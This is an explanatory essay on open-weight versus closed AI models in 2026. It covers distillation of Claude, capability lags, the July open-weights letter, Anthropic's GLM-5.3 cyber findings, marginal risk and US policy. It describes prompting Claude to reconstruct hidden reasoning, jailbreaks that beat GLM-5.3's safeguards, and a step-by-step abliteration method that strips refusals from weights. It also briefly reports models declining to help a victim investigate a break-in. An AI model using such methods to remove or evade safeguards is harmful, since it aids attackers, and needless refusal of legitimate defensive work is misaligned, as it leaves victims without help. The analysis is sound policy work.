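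In some of the alleged requests, DeepSeek tried to recover hidden reasoning by asking Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The responses would provide the kind of training material that OpenAI withheld with o1.

These are one company's claims about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic based them on account records that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and used the findings to argue for them. However, the claims are specific, and distillation of this kind is technically easy.

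The amount of data each developer obtained is a guide to how much it could have learned. Epoch AI suggests MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain roughly 1.2 billion tokens, while Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 took around 4 billion. So MiniMax could have gained a great deal, but DeepSeek's data looks too small to explain most of what its models can do.

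Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, can only copy abilities that appear in those answers. In a test by British and American government institutes, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation may explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's public answers contain little that could teach the skill. This is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that Moonshot had less computing power and concentrated on other tasks.

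If Anthropic's account is right, rivals acquired some of Claude's abilities by training on its answers, even though its weights were private. The developers Anthropic accused also release open-weight models, so anyone could then get those abilities. This method, called distillation, spreads capability without the benefits of transparency, because Claude's answers don't reveal what data Anthropic used or why the model behaves as it does.

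### The current lag of open-weight models

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, in November 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 index points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

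The lag is longer in some fields. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

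GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks, but in the simulation it matched only one released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulation it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models even then, so DeepSeek's lag there was longer than the headline range. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

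Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects its research on the subject, gives two other recent measurements. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own cyber index. In September, open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. The two institutions use different tests, so Epoch AI's longer cyber lag doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

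| Test | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test | Leading open models | About 7 months |

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models trail closed ones, perhaps because developers train with those tests in mind. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, so an apparent four-month gap could be nearly eight months. But it also warns that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because hosting companies don't always run open models at full quality.

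A lag also measures how long ago a closed model reached the score an open model has now. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on another index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already reached 60, and the 3.4 months don't predict how long an open model will take to reach that score. Models with equal scores may also differ in usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely too strong, but they consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many commercial coding tasks.

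### What a lag shows about openness

The lag is a rough estimate of how much sooner people would get a capability if the leading developer released its weights. If others would release something equally good four months later anyway, releasing the weights gives people the capability about four months sooner. This supports Bostrom's view that the short-term effect is small, although four months could matter a great deal for a dangerous capability.

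The effect of a release by an open-weight developer may be smaller still. Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scores 149.9 on Epoch AI's index, about two weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. If 8 points correspond to four months, the 1.7-point difference is worth less than one month, and it is well within the margin of error. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, users would have lost very little on this measure, but only because Z.ai and others also release theirs. If every developer stopped releasing weights, the four-month lag would no longer hold, and the effect could be much larger.

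The lag between closed and open models doesn't show how open developers caught up. They might have read published methods, distilled closed models, hired experienced staff or solved the problems independently, and any of these would shorten the lag. The lag would also fall to zero if a leading developer published its best weights, even if no other developer had learned a new technique. Companies do change their release policies. Epoch AI notes that Baidu opened its models after R1's success, while Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of becoming less open.

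Country and computing power complicate the comparison further. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, where developers have fewer advanced chips. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Much of the apparent gap between open and closed models may therefore reflect differences in access to chips. To isolate the effect of openness, researchers would need to compare similar developers, or similar techniques, that differ mainly in what was published. The GPT-3 and o1 cases offer a crude comparison of this kind, but they occurred four years apart, and the AI industry changed greatly in between.

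### Products, capability and the limits of computing

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes putting existing models into products from advancing what models can do. Released weights are most useful for products. For example, a small software company can build one by adapting a model to its customers' documents. Low running costs also help. AISI estimated that one long run of its network simulation cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though the cheaper model got less far.

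Advancing capability takes far more computing. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai, which makes the GLM models) combined, according to Epoch AI. A published method doesn't necessarily narrow such a gap. If GRPO halves the computing every developer needs for a given result, a company with ten times the processors keeps its tenfold advantage. Richer companies can also copy from poorer ones, especially those that publish everything. Even a company that understood a rival's new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, during which the rival would move further ahead.

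A shared idea helps most when the recipient already has enough processors to use it, as DeepMind did after GPT-3. Epoch AI concludes that distillation is the most effective way for poorer laboratories to catch up, because it helps them more than it helps the leaders. But it doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, and the leaders could make distillation less effective by offering their best models only to selected customers.

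Talent is harder to copy than a method. Cottier estimated that a team replicating GPT-3 needed at least two years' combined experience training models with billions of parameters. Leading American companies can pay for such people. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjustment for the cost of living.

Data was a minor obstacle for the developers who followed GPT-3, since raw web text was cheap compared with computing. It has probably become a larger one. Epoch AI estimates that training data per parameter in open-weight models has more than tripled each year since 2022. Reasoning models also need large collections of problems whose answers a program can check, and a developer that can't distil a rival's model has to build these collections itself.

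### What each component reveals and passes on

Seger and colleagues recommend that standards for releasing AI models be based on the risks of each combination of components. The ratings below are judgements based on what outsiders have done with each component, but components can be more useful together than separately. For example, the researchers who traced Olmo's harmful behaviour to particular examples needed the weights, code and data.

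| Component | What it reveals | Capability it passes on | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Medium | Low | A datasheet can answer many questions, but readers have to take the developer's word for it. Test results may also tell rivals which ideas are worth copying. |
| Data structure | Medium | Low | The list of fields in X's code exposed a political label, but it doesn't help anyone train a model. |
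| Code for a ranking or scoring system | Medium | Low | Readers can find fixed rules but not what the trained model does. A competitor would still lack the users and their data. |
| Framework | Low | Medium | Many developers use the same one, so it reveals little about any model. Megatron-LM saved several teams work, but only teams with many processors could benefit fully. |
| Training code and methods | Medium | High for rich laboratories, low for most others | DeepSeek's paper explains how R1 learned to reason and warns of dead ends. Using it on a leading model still takes a large budget. |
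| Training data | High | Medium | Outsiders can search it for books, test questions or illegal images. Raw text is a small part of a model's cost, but answers collected from a stronger model can be worth much more. |
| Checkpoints | High if the data is public, otherwise medium | Low | Researchers can see when a model learned something and match it to the data. The final weights are usually more capable. |
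| Weights | Medium | High | Anyone can run new tests but can't trace most behaviour to its source without the data. Anyone with suitable hardware gets the finished capability at once. |

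## Whether faster spread does harm or good

Releasing a model's weights spreads its capabilities easily, so American companies and politicians argued in 2026 over whether powerful open-weight models were dangerous. Neither side disputed that openness speeds this spread, and the companies defending open weights described it as their aim.

### The July letter and Anthropic's report

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). He was trying to head off a possible ban, according to Fortune (2026). Counts of the signatories differ, mainly because companies kept adding their names. Krikorian, whose employer Mozilla signed, counted 35 in the first version. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft put the total at more than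 270 the next day. The later list includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

The signatories want AI to spread into "factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms, and main street businesses". They argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that closed models can also fail or be hacked, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

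On 29 September, Anthropic published the most detailed warning on the other side. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai had released in August, and found that it could build complete exploits (programs that use software flaws to break into a computer) without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

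Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", but he prefers targeted controls to a blanket ban. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restriction a greater risk than open models. It accepts that the use of Chinese models in some infrastructure may merit discussion, but doesn't think this justifies favouring closed models in general.

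Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open ones. Anthropic's finding about GLM-5.3's ability has some independent support, since CAISI had also judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### Releases that nobody can recall

A company that runs a closed model can screen requests, close accounts and fix safeguards that fail. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't do any of this to their copies. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

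Users can also remove the safeguards that a developer trains into a model. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 with a technique called abliteration. The altered model refused less often but could still do most of its normal tasks.

In its usual form, abliteration begins with two sets of requests, some that the model refuses and some that it answers. Researchers average the model's internal activity for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction associated with refusing, which they scale to a length of 1 and call r. They then change the weights so that the model removes this direction from its activity x:

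new activity = x − (x · r) r

If the activity were two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal direction were (0, 1), the edit would leave (3, 0). Real models use thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The edit requires no retraining, so it costs very little compared with building the model.

Krikorian doubts that the power to revoke access is much use. He argues that it comes from a company's contract with its customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. About two million open models are already on the sharing site Hugging Face, and the companies releasing the strongest ones are mostly beyond the US government's reach.

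He is right that an American ban could not remove GLM-5.3 from anyone's computer. But malicious users do sign up for closed services when those services offer the best tools. Anthropic, for example, blamed fraudulent accounts for distillation, and new accounts allegedly replaced the ones that were banned. Control over a closed model therefore makes misuse slower and easier to detect, but does not reliably prevent it.

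Nobody can undo a release, so its timing matters. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Two weeks is enough to find and fix some flaws, but many organisations take longer to install a fix.

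### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The July letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. An incident at Hugging Face that month supports this argument. The company used Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in after American models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A filter that blocks questions about hacking can also block questions from the victim of an attack. The Cato Institute also cites this case, but it wrongly names Claude as the attacker, when the agents responsible were OpenAI's.

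Defenders can also benefit without a public release. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it considered able to build sophisticated exploits on its own. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. This is good evidence for giving defenders a head start, but a small company with an urgent problem may not be selected.

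Attackers may gain more from speed than defenders, even if both have the same model. In one of Anthropic's tests, described by Kumari, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about a recently disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser and a second known flaw. It combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

Suppose a fix is available as soon as a flaw becomes public, and computers install it at random times over the next 30 days. If attackers need two weeks to build an exploit, the average computer is exposed for about four days. If they need eight hours, it is exposed for nearly 15 days. A defender with the same AI model may write the fix sooner, but that doesn't speed up its installation at a hospital, for example. Over a longer period, defenders could gain more by finding flaws before a program is released. The balance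 of harm and good therefore depends on how quickly people repair software, and it may be worst soon after a capability first spreads.

### How much one release adds

An open model may help an attacker who could have got the same help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models, web searches and other tools.

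Kapoor and colleagues' test has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out some of these steps. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, but saw a stronger case for concern about fake sexual images of real people.

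The exercise is worth repeating for GLM-5.3. The threat is that criminals who cannot build exploits themselves will use the model to build them. The existing risk depends on what those criminals could obtain before the model was released.

| Model | Who could use it | Evidence of cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, from June 2026 | About level with Claude Opus 4.6, but took full control of a program in none of the sampled tasks in an Anthropic test |
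| Kimi K3 | Anyone, from July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations, from spring 2026 | 56 complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, from late August 2026 | 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, and full control in 4 per cent of the sampled tasks in Anthropic's test |

The comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and the finding on Kimi K3 come from CAISI. Kumari reports the other results. Chance could easily explain the difference between 50 and 56 exploits, so GLM-5.3 was roughly as good as Mythos Preview on this test. But most criminals had no access to Mythos Preview, so the two earlier open models are the fairer comparison. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 at building exploits. It added less to the ability to find flaws because, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety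 debate* (2026) points out, researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such advanced models.

Existing defences reduce the risk but don't remove it. The Chrome test used flaws that were already public, so anyone who had installed the fixes would have been safe from that exploit. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown browser flaws, which had no fixes yet, and to build an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer.

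There is little evidence of actual harm. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may not discover which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

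GLM-5.3's release therefore seems to have added a real capability, though any added harm is unproven. Its effect may also be temporary, since another developer would probably have released something similar within months. In that case, the release gave attackers access some months earlier and left defenders that much less time to prepare.

The marginal-risk test doesn't measure the combined effect of successive model releases. Suppose each release raises the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent over the level before it. Every developer can truthfully claim to have added little, but after ten releases the number has risen by 63 per cent. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, each becomes part of the baseline for the next. The test is useful for judging one developer's choice, but a government also needs to know how much risk the releases add in total.

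### Whether openness spreads power

Supporters of open models expect that wide access will lower prices and limit the power of a few companies. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 study of open-sourcing highly capable models, considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West disputed this expectation in *Why "Open" AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024). They accepted that openness can make a system easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but argued that building or running a large model still takes processors, data and skilled labour, and that a few firms control much of the supply. Those firms can also gain from openness. Outsiders who learn a company's free framework become easier for it to hire, and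 their improvements fit into its products. A company can also use the language of openness to argue against regulation.

The July letter fits this description quite well. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell processors, signed it, as did the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The signatories also asked the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets. Those requests would make little sense if published weights alone let newcomers compete on equal terms.

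But the market for models has changed more than the critique might suggest. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that open-weight models handled 54 per cent of tokens on 25 August on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects applications to models. Several Chinese models drove the increase. One day's figure from one service is weak evidence about the whole market, though Mozilla's figures from OpenRouter also showed Chinese open models doing well. Their developers have gained influence over what programmers use despite having fewer advanced chips than their American rivals.

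Openness has therefore moved some power from one group of companies to another, and made it easier for customers to leave a supplier they dislike. It has done much less for people who can't afford to train or host a model. Widder, Whittaker and West's argument about computing power is convincing, but it isn't a reason to prefer closed models, whose owners also control the weights.

Krikorian adds that control of the weights may matter less than it used to. One developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse's advice line from the same model. The two differ in their surrounding software, which determines what the model can see, remember and do. If a company controls that software and a customer's stored history, the customer may find it hard to leave even when the model is open. He compares these customers to farmers who own their tractors but depend on the manufacturer's software.

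### Weights, data and code pose different risks

Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 is about the model's weights. A criminal can use them to build exploits without understanding how Z.ai gave the model that ability. Publishing a description of the training data would not have let the criminal do this, nor would publishing a list of the fields in a welfare office's records or the rules X uses to rank posts. Such releases can still expose private records or help people manipulate a rule, but the remedies for those problems have little to do with stopping cyberattacks.

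The effect of publishing training methods is harder to judge. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios. If the company published those environments, a criminal with a laptop would gain little, but a rival with enough processors could train a similar model. Sharing methods may also take away a leading developer's option to pause. And if a developer published all its code and data, a rich organisation could train its own version of the unpublished weights. The distinction between releasing code and data and releasing weights is therefore weakest for the most capable models.

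Most current releases are not a test of this problem, because their developers publish only the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights under a permissive licence but did not disclose the training data or methods specific to that model, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Releasing the weights still allows some scrutiny. Anthropic needed them to make its altered copy of GLM-5.3, so outsiders learned how fragile the safeguards were partly because the model was open.

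A rule based on what a model can do would handle these differences better than a rule against openness. Ai2 can publish everything about a small research model with little effect on cybersecurity, because better hacking tools are already available. If a model can build new exploits, its developer could describe the data and safety tests in detail but delay releasing the weights.

### United States policy on open models

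Until 2026 the federal government mostly supported open weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open weights for risks without restricting them, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged their development.

Concern about Chinese models has since complicated this position. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes China's advanced AI as a serious and growing threat and counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable systems. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. But Congress has not passed a law against releasing or downloading open weights.

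The proposed Open-Source AI Leadership Act would instead promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversary" countries. Its sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, said it addresses growing dangers to national security and the economy. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) and Global Times reported in September that Congress had advanced the bill, but it has not become law.

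The bill responds to the fear that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese models. Public warnings might persuade a bank to choose another supplier, but they won't discourage a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3, and might draw attention to what it can do. Promoting American models would speed diffusion further. Nothing in the published descriptions of the bill suggests that it would make developers disclose their training data.

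The FRONTIER Act, a separate proposal introduced in July, addresses transparency. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the act would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. But the larger package it came from could also reduce transparency, because it would override some state laws for three years, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

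Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to have the power to stop deployment of catastrophically risky models. For an open-weight model, officials would have to use that power before the developer published the weights.
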